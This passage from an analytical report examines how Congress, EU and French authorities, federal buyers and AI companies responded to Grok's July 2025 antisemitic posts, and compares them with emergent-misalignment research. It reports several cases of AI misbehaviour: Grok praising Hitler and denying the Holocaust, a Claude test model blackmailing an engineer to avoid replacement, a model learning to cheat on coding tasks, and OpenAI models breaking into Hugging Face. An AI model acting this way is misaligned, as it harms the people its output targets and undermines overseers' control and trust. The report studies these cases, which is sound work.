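The senators treated the July posts as part of a pattern. They wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, and that xAI had already blamed Grok's Holocaust remark in May on an "unauthorized modification". xAI had then promised extra checks on changes to Grok's prompts, and the senators asked what those checks were. This was probably the most awkward question in either letter, because xAI said the July failure also came from instructions that nobody had meant to use.

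Members of Congress don't need legal grounds to write a letter, so their stated reasons are better evidence of what bothered them than a regulator's would be. The House members and senators who wrote objected to both the content of Grok's posts and their reach. The House members called Grok's embrace of Hitler "a new low for AI development", stressed X's role in public discussion, and feared that children had seen the sexual fantasies about Will Stancil. The senators warned that putting Grok into X and Tesla would promote antisemitism on several platforms. These reasons fit both the deployment explanation and the content explanation.

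### xAI's reply

xAI answered the House members in August. Jewish Insider obtained the reply, in which Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, repeated the explanation of 12 July in firmer terms. Lim wrote that no change to Grok's weights, training data or fine-tuning had played a part, and that the problem was confined to the software connecting Grok to X.

If xAI's denial is accurate, new fine-tuning did not cause the posts, and the theory that Grok was a new case of emergent misalignment is wrong. The denial is some evidence, because a company lawyer writing to Congress has good reason to be careful. But nobody outside xAI has checked it, and it covers only that one incident. The members of Congress had asked what was behind the improvement Musk announced on 4 July. The passages that Jewish Insider quotes don't answer that question or address whether Grok's training data contained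 Nazi material.

Lim also wrote that xAI does "extensive evaluations" before any update. This is hard to reconcile with her description of the cause as an "unintended update", since a company can hardly evaluate a change it does not know it is making. She said xAI had since added pre-release tests. Suozzi replied that he was encouraged by the thorough response, and warned that AI companies racing to build the most successful product must watch for bigoted output.

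The senators had set a deadline of 11 August. It is unclear whether xAI answered them.

Neither letter could force xAI to act, and it is unclear whether Congress held a hearing on the posts or passed any law because of them. When the senators wrote, Washington had not yet addressed the ethical questions raised by an owner who steers a chatbot's opinions, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language*. The Defense Department signed a contract with xAI between the two letters.

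Virginia and Oregon sued Grok's owner over sexual images in November 2026. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in *Wired*, says that the states accuse the company of deliberately keeping its safeguards weak to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. The senators had raised a similar question about antisemitism, but the states can pursue their accusation in court.

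### What the Digital Services Act requires

On 10 July, two days after the posts, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission was in touch with X and national authorities. Kroet quotes him explaining that the DSA applied because X already counted as a very large platform and Grok was part of it, so X had to assess the risks Grok posed.

*European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies two relevant articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Both apply to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires X to assess the systemic risks of its services, including the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. X must do this at least once a year, and again before it adds a feature likely to have a critical effect on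 those risks. Article 35 requires X to reduce the risks, for example by redesigning a feature, moderating it more strictly or testing it more thoroughly.

A single illegal post does not break these rules. In a case about the Hitler posts, the Commission would have to ask whether X had considered that a chatbot replying in public threads might copy antisemitic posts, and what it had done about that risk. Vergnolle concluded that X could not lawfully have left Grok out of its annual risk reports, because Grok is either part of X's own service or a system related to it. She also found that X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", so a report that covered Grok might not have been much more thorough.

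The penalty can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. In July 2025 it was unclear whether Musk could be held personally liable. If so, the Commission would also have counted the revenue of his other companies, such as SpaceX. That question may matter less now that SpaceX has bought xAI, and X with it.

### The Commission's case against X

Politicians in the European Parliament wanted a faster response. In *Lessons from Grok*, a statement on the website of the liberal group Renew Europe, Stuer (2025) called that week's events shameful and demanded immediate action. Group member Sandro Gozi urged the Commission to open a formal inquiry. Swindle reports that the Commission instead called xAI representatives to a meeting on 15 July.

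On 19 September the European Commission sent X a request for information about Grok. The questions covered the antisemitic content from the middle of the year, according to the Commission's press text, carried by IT-Online. A company can be fined for giving incorrect or incomplete answers to such a request, so X had more reason to answer the Commission than xAI had to answer Congress. In November, after Grok had posted Holocaust denial in French, a Commission representative told Combs that Grok's output was "appalling" and that hate speech had no place online in Europe. xAI responded to Combs's request for comment with "Legacy media lies."

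The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026, which it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). A new investigation concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so. The Commission also extended a 2023 investigation into how X chooses which posts to show users, and it now covers X's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok, as PPC Land reports.

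The notice gives manipulated sexual images, including possible child sexual abuse material, as its example of illegal content. It also mentions gender-based violence and harm to well-being, but not antisemitism or hate speech. The longer press text mentions the antisemitic posts only as a subject of the September request. The Commission could still examine them, since "illegal content" is a broad category, and it presumably has X's answers about them. Judging by what the Commission has published, the case is mostly about sexual images, but how much of its work concerns antisemitism is not public.

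The timing also suggests that the images mattered more. The Commission opened no formal case on Grok for more than six months after the Hitler posts, but opened one about four weeks after sexualised images began to flood X. The chatbot, the platform and the law were the same, so deployment alone cannot explain the difference in speed. However, the Commission had been collecting information since September, which may have let it move faster in January.

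Even then, the Commission did not impose emergency measures. It saw no need for them because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters, according to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*.

The Grok case was still undecided in early December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote about it. The next stage would be preliminary findings, in which the Commission sets out the breaches it believes it has found. The company can then reply. In a similar case against Meta, the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach that stage. It opened proceedings in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements, also about poor risk assessment, on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Grok case was then only ten months old.

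The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have an EU court annul an earlier fine against the company over blue checkmarks, Cook and Chan report. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission can't enforce the DSA over images of child abuse, which are clearly illegal, it will struggle with more contested content. Much of what Grok wrote in July 2025 is contested in this way, since a sneer about a Jewish surname may not be a crime even in the several EU countries where Holocaust denial is.

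### The French criminal inquiry

French prosecutors are treating antisemitic posts by Grok as a possible crime, but those posts date from November 2025, not July. In a reply in French, Grok claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson 2025) reports that Grok also listed Jewish public figures. The denial had a million views by 19 November, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. Grok later posted that its reply had been wrong and cited the evidence for the murders, according to *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (Davies 2026).

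The official reaction took days. Several ministers, including the industry minister Roland Lescure, reported the posts to the Paris prosecutor under a rule that requires officials to flag possible crimes. The prosecutor added the posts to an inquiry into X open since January 2025 and said that investigators would examine how the AI worked. Two French rights groups also filed a criminal complaint. One, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, argued that the denial was predictable because X's algorithms favour hateful content and its moderation is lacking (joint statement in LDH, 2025).

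Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. *Paris prosecutors raid X offices* (Corbet, 2026) mentions Grok's praise of Hitler only as background. Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, did not attend voluntary interviews on 20 April.

In May the prosecutor handed the inquiry to investigating judges and listed nine suspected offences. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the list in translation. One offence is contesting crimes against humanity "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok". Two concern sexual images, five concern data, private messages or the workings of the platform, and one concerns illegal transactions. The French case thus explicitly includes antisemitism, unlike the Commission's notice, but only as a small part.

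The prosecutor also asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, Reuters reports. A French judge does this to name somebody as a suspect when the evidence is serious or consistent. It can lead to a trial but is not a conviction. The Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry* calls the May decision an indictment, which overstates it. The article also says that the US Justice Department reportedly refused to help the French investigators. Yaccarino had left X four months before the Auschwitz posts, so it is hard to see how that offence could involve her.

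The judges do not seem to have placed Musk under formal investigation by late August 2026. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for that step in a book due out on 2 September. Musk and X say the inquiry is political. If the investigators examine how Grok works, they might learn things that xAI has not published, but their findings would concern the Grok of November and might not apply to the Grok of July.

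### Official interest in the experiments

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that collects news about harm from AI. The monitor's software classified the insecure-code experiment by Evans and his colleagues as an "AI Incident", the OECD's term for an event in which AI has caused harm, rather than a "hazard", an event in which it could cause harm. The explanation the software generated was that the models had actually produced the harmful answers, so the danger was not just theoretical.

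This is a poor reason, because the researchers produced the answers on purpose and were the ones who read them. Yet the entry lists the general public as affected and death among the types of harm. It also says that dangerous advice "can harm communities and individuals", which describes a hazard. The software had better grounds for giving Grok's Auschwitz post the same label. The OECD's *French Authorities Investigate Grok AI for Holocaust Denial Content on X* (2025) explains that the post had spread in public and broken the law. Because the label does not distinguish a post with a million views from a laboratory test, it is of little use for measuring official concern. The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's content as the view of the organisation or its members.

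Some officials knew about the research because Berg and Rosenblatt had shown their results to senators and White House staff. It is not known what those officials did with the results. Thirty-five members of Congress signed one or both of the letters about Grok. Neither letter cites the research, though both contain questions about training that it would have made more precise.

It is not clear whether any legislature has held a hearing on emergent misalignment, or whether official reports have drawn on it. Regulators have little legal basis to act on the finding in any case. The DSA covers services that people use, and the EU's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. French prosecutors would need a public statement to act on. Government institutes that test AI systems are more likely to have used the finding. They could, for instance, give a model narrow extra training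 and then question it on unrelated subjects, and they would not necessarily publish the results.

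## How customers, government buyers and AI companies responded

### The week after the posts

xAI's business plans went ahead almost unchanged in the week after Grok praised Hitler. The company released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts. Tesla, Musk's car company, began adding Grok to its cars on 12 July, the day xAI apologised. On 14 July xAI announced Grok for Government, a range of products for public agencies, along with a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

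xAI also said that day that its products were on the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for all federal agencies. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, quotes both departments. The Defense Department was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies it had chosen, and the GSA welcomed all American companies that accepted its terms. Neither comment refers to the posts.

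Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X that week. She gave no reason and had reportedly been planning to leave for a long time, so her departure is poor evidence that Grok had damaged the business.

### The federal offer that left Grok out

The best evidence of a lost sale comes from the GSA. In the summer of 2025 it was arranging for AI companies to offer their chatbots to federal agencies at token prices, and it planned to include Grok. In mid-August *Wired* reported that the GSA had dropped Grok shortly before announcing the offer. According to Landymore's summary of the story, *Grok's "MechaHitler" Meltdown Reportedly Cost xAI a Massive Government Contract*, the agency's leaders met xAI in June and came away so enthusiastic that their own staff asked whether they were sure. In the week after the posts, the leaders were still asking about progress on Grok. One employee said the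 staff's response was "Do you not read a newspaper?" Staff were then told to remove Grok.

*Wired* had emails that documented the talks, but its evidence that the posts were to blame was weaker. It cited two people who believed this. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract* calls them "company employees", while Landymore's account reads as though they worked for the government. If they worked for xAI, they may only have been guessing about the GSA's decision.

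FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* supports some of the story. FedScoop's own source confirmed that the GSA and xAI had met on 4 June, and its reporters found an xAI service agreement marked as approved by the GSA on 26 June. On 5 August GSA (2025) announced that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had joined the Multiple Award Schedule. Grok was not among them, although xAI had said three weeks earlier that agencies could already buy it through the schedule. By mid-August the reseller Carahsoft had also stopped listing xAI's products for federal buyers.

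The GSA neither confirmed nor denied that the posts were the reason. It told FedScoop that its evaluations were still under way and that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination". Zach Whitman, the GSA's chief AI officer, had said earlier that month that a safety team was still testing Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Musk and President Trump quarrelled publicly in June, and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies. The quarrel is an unlikely reason for the GSA's decision to drop Grok in July or August, because the agency's leaders kept pursuing Grok for weeks afterward, but it may have made the decision easier.

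The setback lasted about seven weeks. On 25 September GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could use Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents over 18 months, until March 2027. Before the deal, the GSA's safety team had tried to reproduce the July faults and find their cause, an official told FedScoop (*xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*). The agency then decided that Grok 4 met its guidelines. The safety team's tests are probably the best sign that the posts had delayed the deal, because the GSA treated the posts as a problem to resolve before it would offer Grok to agencies.

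The official did not say whether the team had reproduced the faults. If xAI was right that they came from retired instructions combined with hostile threads on X, a test of the model alone could easily have missed them, and would have been weak evidence of whether the public Grok account was safe.

More than 30 advocacy groups objected to the use of Grok in government, arguing that it conflicted with the Trump administration's own policy against ideological bias in AI. The deal went ahead four days after Musk and Trump shook hands at a memorial service and talked in public for the first time since their quarrel. *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents* (Roytburg, 2025) suggested that the deal could signal a thaw between them. The safety tests and the reconciliation happened over the same few weeks, so it is hard to say which helped xAI more.

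xAI lost almost no direct revenue. At 42 cents each, a thousand agencies would have paid $420 in total. OpenAI and Anthropic charged a dollar per agency and Google 47 cents, so none of the four companies was making money from these offers. heise's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract* made the same point in August, when the deal still looked lost.

Companies offer such prices because they hope that federal workers will come to depend on their product and that agencies will later pay full price. A seven-week delay could therefore have kept xAI from winning some users. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) counted more than 400 federal uses of AI in 2025 that named a supplier. Only three involved Grok, compared with 234 for OpenAI's models (including Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on them), 33 for Google's and 26 for Anthropic's.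 But agencies could buy Grok under the deal only in the last three months of that year, and the count leaves out the Pentagon.

The people Reuters interviewed gave other reasons for Grok's poor showing. A Pentagon source said it was "just not the best model out there". In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs because, according to a person familiar with the matter, Grok hadn't met its requirements. The chief executive of a company that sells AI software to businesses suggested that Grok lacked the security that federal agencies need. None of them mentioned the Hitler posts, though a buyer worried about Grok's reliability might have had them in mind.

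### The Pentagon contract and the letters about it

On 14 July, six days after the posts and while GSA staff were questioning the Grok deal, the Defense Department's office for data and AI announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Each contract was for up to $200 million, though the department had not promised to spend that much. The companies were to develop AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

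Ten Jewish House Democrats, led by Laura Friedman, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the posts had been "not isolated but widespread, repeated, and shockingly detailed". According to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*, they asked whether Musk could change the military's version of Grok by himself or access classified information through it. They also asked what would prevent unauthorised changes, and whether the department had audited Grok to ensure that its own use couldn't produce anything like the July posts.

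The question about unauthorised changes was reasonable because xAI had by then blamed two failures in three months on changes it had not intended. The question about Musk's influence went further, because xAI had never said that he caused the posts. But he had promised a different Grok four days before them, and the members of Congress feared he could also change a military system.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter of 10 September was mainly about how xAI had got the contract. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), published by her office, quotes a former Pentagon contracting official as saying that xAI's inclusion "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. Warren cited "MechaHitler" and Grok's call for a second Holocaust as signs of missing safety features, but none of her five questions was about antisemitism. They covered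 Musk's contacts with officials while he worked for the government, whether his cost-cutting team had reviewed the contract, xAI's tasks, how the department would use Grok, and who would be accountable if it failed.

It is unclear whether Hegseth answered either letter. The contract survived both.

### Grok on military networks in 2026

During a visit to SpaceX early in 2026, Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for AI chatbots. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) objected in a letter of 9 February, citing Grok's antisemitic remarks of the previous summer and its fake pornographic images. Later that month xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems.

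The posts confirmed doubts that at least some officials already had about Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that in November 2024 the National Security Agency found security problems in Grok that rival models did not have. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly because its safeguards were weak and xAI had not tried hard enough to break its own model in testing.

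The GSA's safety team had also grown more critical since clearing Grok 4. According to the *Journal*, the team reported to senior officials that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not limited to unusual cases. That sounds much like Grok's behavior in July 2025 and fits the critics' view that Grok had too little safety training, though the report is presumably about later versions.

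Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official in charge of federal purchasing, said the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on the schedule. Staff had orders to put xAI's logo on USAi, the site where federal employees can try different models. The logo went up, but Grok stayed off the site, largely because of safety concerns.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned in February 2026. The *Journal* attributes this in part to his worry that safety had become an afterthought. His team had circulated memos on whether Grok met government ethics standards. In response to the newspaper, a Pentagon spokesman called xAI one of "America's national champion frontier AI companies".

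In March, eight months after the posts, Warren, a leading critic of the contract, wrote to Hegseth again. This time she asked for the classified agreement and any safety tests. In the letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), she used the posts mostly as background. She listed antisemitic output among Grok's failings, between advice on committing murder and sexual images of children, but her questions were about leaks, cyberattacks and mistakes in choosing targets.

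Grok went live on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, on 31 August 2026, together with ChatGPT. The Pentagon had cleared both to handle sensitive but unclassified information, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). About three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use the site. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the addition as part of a push to use AI in everyday military work.

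The Pentagon was interested in Grok partly because xAI accepted a contract that permitted any lawful use, whereas Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems. A federal district judge ruled in August that this was illegal, but a separate case was still before an appeals court in September.

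By then the military was using Grok on Maven, a system that helps commanders analyse intelligence. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said users found Grok "way faster" than Claude or ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending his own policy, and earlier in the year a Pentagon source had told Reuters that many staff preferred other companies' tools.

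Military buyers had more reason to worry about the July posts if the cause, which is disputed, lay in Grok's weights rather than in the software that connected it to X. A fault in the weights could have carried over to military networks unless xAI had since corrected it in training, but a fault in that software would not have.

### Businesses, advertisers and investors

Private customers are harder to track than government ones because companies rarely announce that they have stopped using a chatbot. Netskope, which monitors web traffic for thousands of companies, told Reuters that the share of employees at those companies who used Grok had fallen from a peak of 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The figures do not show when the fall began. A Netskope executive said Grok was not going to become mainstream in American companies, but he did not link this to the posts.

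Consumers do not seem to have left in large numbers. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and published its finances before selling shares to the public. Citing that filing, Social Media Today reports that Grok had about 117 million monthly users in early 2026 and that revenue from X and Grok subscriptions rose by $365 million in 2025. But annual totals could hide a drop in July 2025 followed by a recovery, and they don't separate people who wanted Grok from people who paid for other features of X.

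Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* reports that X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, before the posts. X sold $1.8 billion of advertising in 2025. Twitter's total revenue was $4.4 billion in 2022, the year Musk bought it, and about 90% of that came from advertising. Advertisers who objected to hateful content on X already had two years of other reasons to leave, and it is not clear that any left because of what Grok wrote.

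xAI and X together lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, four times as much as the year before. SpaceX, in its share prospectus, puts the increase down to computing, buildings and staff, partly offset by higher revenue. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports revenue of $818 million for the first quarter of 2026, close to the quarterly average for 2025. There is no sign of a collapse, though revenue does not seem to have been growing fast either.

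The prospectus warns investors that Grok's "Spicy" image-making mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could lead to harmful or discriminatory content, regulatory scrutiny and a backlash from advertisers. The investigations it cites as examples concern sexual images, including images of children. Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* connects the warning to the July posts, which it says were "bad for business", but gives no figure for the damage. SpaceX's decision to buy xAI is weak evidence of what investors thought, because Musk controlled both companies.

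Anthropic, where one of the harshest critics of xAI's safety practices had worked, agreed in May 2026 to pay Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use xAI's data centres. The annual total of $15 billion is nearly five times what X and xAI earned in 2025. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic was buying computing power and not Grok, so the deal is not an endorsement of the chatbot, but Grok's bad reputation did not stop Anthropic from doing business with its owner.

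### What AI companies did with the research

The finding by Betley's group involved no product that customers could stop buying, so the commercial response came from AI companies, mostly as research. OpenAI published its study of the "toxic persona" feature in June 2025, four months after the preprint. Anthropic followed in November with its study of a Claude model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Both companies looked for the fault in their own models and published what they found, including results that reflected poorly on their ordinary training methods.

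Anthropic made the clearest change in practice of any company. When it published the cheating study, it said it had started training Claude with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model that cheating is acceptable. It recommended the method as a backstop in case a model finds a way to cheat that its developers have missed.

OpenAI's researchers suggested that developers could catch misalignment early in training by monitoring the internal features linked to it. It is unclear whether OpenAI does this with the models it sells, or whether it uses the researchers' method of repairing a misaligned model with good data.

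OpenAI also sells fine-tuning, and the finding seems to have changed that service less. A customer can upload examples to OpenAI's platform and receive a private copy of a model trained on them. The platform still accepted Berg and Rosenblatt's insecure code months after the finding became public, and studies published in 2026 report fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on such code.

Better filters might not solve this. Insecure code looks much like the work of a careless programmer, and the right-leaning economics answers in Graham's experiment contained nothing that a filter should reject. A company could instead test each customer's model on unrelated questions before anyone uses it, which is roughly how Betley's group found the problem. This test would catch the original insecure-code model but could miss one whose bad behaviour appears only when a question resembles the training data.

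xAI's changes after 8 July were of a different sort. They were repairs to Grok's instructions and release checks, in line with its view that the model was sound. The company made them quickly, and it had to, because the public was using the product. Anthropic's change affects how it trains new models and took months of research to develop, but other laboratories can try the method and report whether it works, as two groups already have, with different results. Outsiders cannot check xAI's repairs in the same way, because it has not published its tests.

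## Whether deployment at scale explains the difference

Grok had millions of users, and the emergent misalignment models had none outside the experiments. According to the deployment explanation, this is why Grok's posts led to bans, official inquiries and a delayed sale while the experiments led mostly to more research. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Grok's posts and the research models' answers were so alike that people would have reacted to them similarly in the same circumstances.
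2. The public was using Grok at scale and was not using the research models.
3. When a chatbot produces such material, the reaction is strong if the public uses it at scale and weak if the public does not.
4. No other difference between the two events accounts for much of the gap.

Grok was in public use, but it is less clear that the outputs in the two cases were alike, since they had different targets and users had provoked them to different degrees. Even so, the answers about Jews that Berg and Rosenblatt collected would probably have caused an uproar if a popular chatbot had posted them.

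The claim that public use explains the difference in reaction has a strict version and a loose one. The strict version is that a strong reaction requires public use, and that public use of a chatbot that praises Nazis always brings one. One exception to either part would refute it. The loose version is that public use makes the reaction stronger. Hardly anyone would deny that, but content, ownership and timing could still matter just as much, so only the strict version would show that the content made no difference.

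### The comparison cases

Any two real events differ in more than one respect, so each case below keeps some of the important factors roughly as they were in July 2025 and changes others.

| Case | Main difference from Grok in July 2025 | In public use? | Heaviest official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | – | Yes, at scale | Letters from Congress, EU questions, a Turkish ban on some posts |
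| Emergent misalignment experiments, February 2025 | Researchers caused the behaviour and were its audience | No | None known |
| Grok on "white genocide" and the Holocaust, May 2025 | Milder content | Yes, at scale | None known at the time |
| Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 and January 2026 | Images of real people, including children | Yes, at scale | National blocks, formal EU proceedings, state lawsuits |
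| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | Another company | Yes, for about a day | None known |
| Gab's chatbot on X, from July 2025 | Smaller audience, extremism intended | Yes, on a small scale | None known |
| Claude Opus 4 blackmail test, May 2025 | Invented scenario, no hate speech | The model was, but only testers saw the behaviour | None known |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Harmful action instead of harmful words | Not the main model | Senate investigation |

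### Three Grok scandals

Grok's failures are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they varied while its owner and platform stayed the same. If public use alone determined how strongly people reacted, each failure should have drawn a similar reaction.

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok spent several hours adding remarks about South Africa to replies on other subjects. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok gave them, then added a passage on attacks on white farmers. Grok did not endorse the "white genocide" claim in that reply, and ended by saying that mainstream analyses had found no conclusive evidence. When later asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, it doubted the figure of six million because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". According to *Grok’s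 Fixation on South Africa*, xAI traced both failures to a change that an employee had made by bypassing the company's code review.

Reporters covered both episodes, but there seems to have been no official response that spring. US senators asked xAI about the Holocaust remark only in July, after Grok had praised Hitler. Nothing suggests that Grok's audience changed much in those eight weeks, so deployment can't explain why officials took up the remark in July but not in May. The Hitler posts were more extreme and explicit, and they led officials to look back at Grok's earlier posts.

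The content explanation fits November 2025 less well. Grok's French post about Auschwitz went further than what it had written in May, but both cast doubt on the Holocaust, and French ministers reported the November post within days. French law and Grok's record since July probably contributed as much to the faster response as the post's wording did.

The sexualised images led to the heaviest response. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) puts the number at about 3 million between 29 December and 9 January. Governments acted quickly, according to articles collected in the AI Incident Database's *Grok Reportedly Generated and Distributed Nonconsensual Sexualized Images of Adults and Minors*. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, British ministers threatened a ban, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. Three US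 senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The Hitler posts, on the same platform, had brought no comparable response. Turkey did impose a ban, but on a different set of replies.

The images are also good evidence that scale matters. Tools for undressing people in photographs existed for years before Grok offered this. Imran Ahmed of the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, said that the earlier tools "have never had the distribution" that Musk gave Grok, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Wider distribution therefore came with a stronger reaction even though the content was roughly the same. Worse content also came with a stronger reaction on the same platform. Neither comparison isolates a single factor, because Grok produced the images by the million, far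 more than the July posts can have numbered, and made them so easily that many more people could take part.

Counting press reports would give a different ranking. The AI Incident Database holds 34 reports on the Hitler posts, 29 on the images and 22 on the "white genocide" replies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the same database, warns against treating the number of reports as a measure of media attention. Still, the counts show that the press covered all three, including the one that officials did not act on.

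### Extremist chatbots from other companies

Microsoft's Tay is the closest match to Grok's July posts in content, since it wrote that Hitler was right and that it hated Jews. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". It said it had tested Tay with filters and varied groups of users, but took full responsibility for missing the weakness the attackers found. In its apology nine years later, xAI also blamed hostile users and an unforeseen flaw.

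Microsoft's chatbot Tay became an international story. BBC's *Microsoft issues apology over racist chatbot fiasco* described a bot that "quickly turned into a holocaust-denying racist". Tay also became a legend on the far right. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, describes "Tay's Law", a belief among far-right users that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist. Some of the people who provoked Grok in July 2025 had evidently been waiting for another chatbot to behave as Tay did.

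Tay had no famous, politically divisive owner, no history of offences and less than a day to build an audience, so its press coverage in 2016 cannot have depended strongly on an owner like Musk or on scale. It depended on a well-known company and on posts that anyone could read. Tay is weaker evidence about governments, because the lack of an official response may have had more to do with the date than with Tay itself. The EU's Digital Services Act did not yet exist, and few ministers in 2016 had any reason to think about chatbots.

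Microsoft also mentioned XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which about 40 million people were using. Tay can't have reached nearly that many people in a day, yet Tay is the one people remember. Wide deployment does not cause a scandal without offensive output.

Gab, Andrew Torba's social network, provides a better test of audience size. The company runs a chatbot, Arya, through an X account called Gab AI. On 12 July 2025, the day xAI apologised, the account began answering any user who tagged it, according to Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI*. In a few weeks it wrote more than 56,000 replies, which appeared on users' screens about 9 million times. Some replies disputed the death toll of the Holocaust, and others claimed that Jews control banks and the media. For comparison, users had tagged Grok in 44 million posts since March.

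This was at least as bad as what Grok wrote and appeared on the same platform, but far fewer people noticed. Blue Square, which campaigns against antisemitism, wrote that the chatbot had been "going under the radar". The Antisemitism Research Center, part of the Combat Antisemitism Movement, complained that "less attention has been paid" to bots built for bigotry than to Grok, though it considered them more disturbing. The Center called Gab AI a fringe tool, and neither organisation mentions any official action against it. Gab had earlier offered a chatbot called "Talk to Adolf Hitler", which the World Jewish Congress criticised in a report that Torba dismissed as "bogus", according to the Daily Dot.

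The Gab case is the best evidence for scale among the cases, but people expected a chatbot from Gab to be antisemitic, and Torba advertised it as one. The company had no mainstream reputation to lose and no federal contract in prospect, while Grok belonged to a company that presented it as truthful and wanted to sell it to governments. The gap in attention could therefore come from the size of the audience, from the lack of surprise or from both. The 9 million views were also far more exposure than the insecure-code model ever had, yet they did not by themselves bring officials into the matter. That counts against the idea that public use of an antisemitic chatbot always causes a strong reaction.

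### Strong reactions without public use

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and published its 120-page safety report, the *System Card* (2025). In one test, the researchers placed the model in a fictional scenario at a company, where it learned from emails that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often threatened to reveal the affair. No customer had encountered this behaviour.

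The story spread widely anyway. A Fortune writer quoted headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail", and asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* called the media attention unsurprising and reported Anthropic's later finding, from tests of 16 models, that the problem was not unique to its own. When Fortune covered those tests in June, it called the original experiment "highly engineered" and quoted the caveat that real deployments usually offer a model more nuanced options. Belshaw's *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read* quotes Anthropic's earlier statement that such behaviour did not seem to reflect a tendency "present in ordinary contexts".

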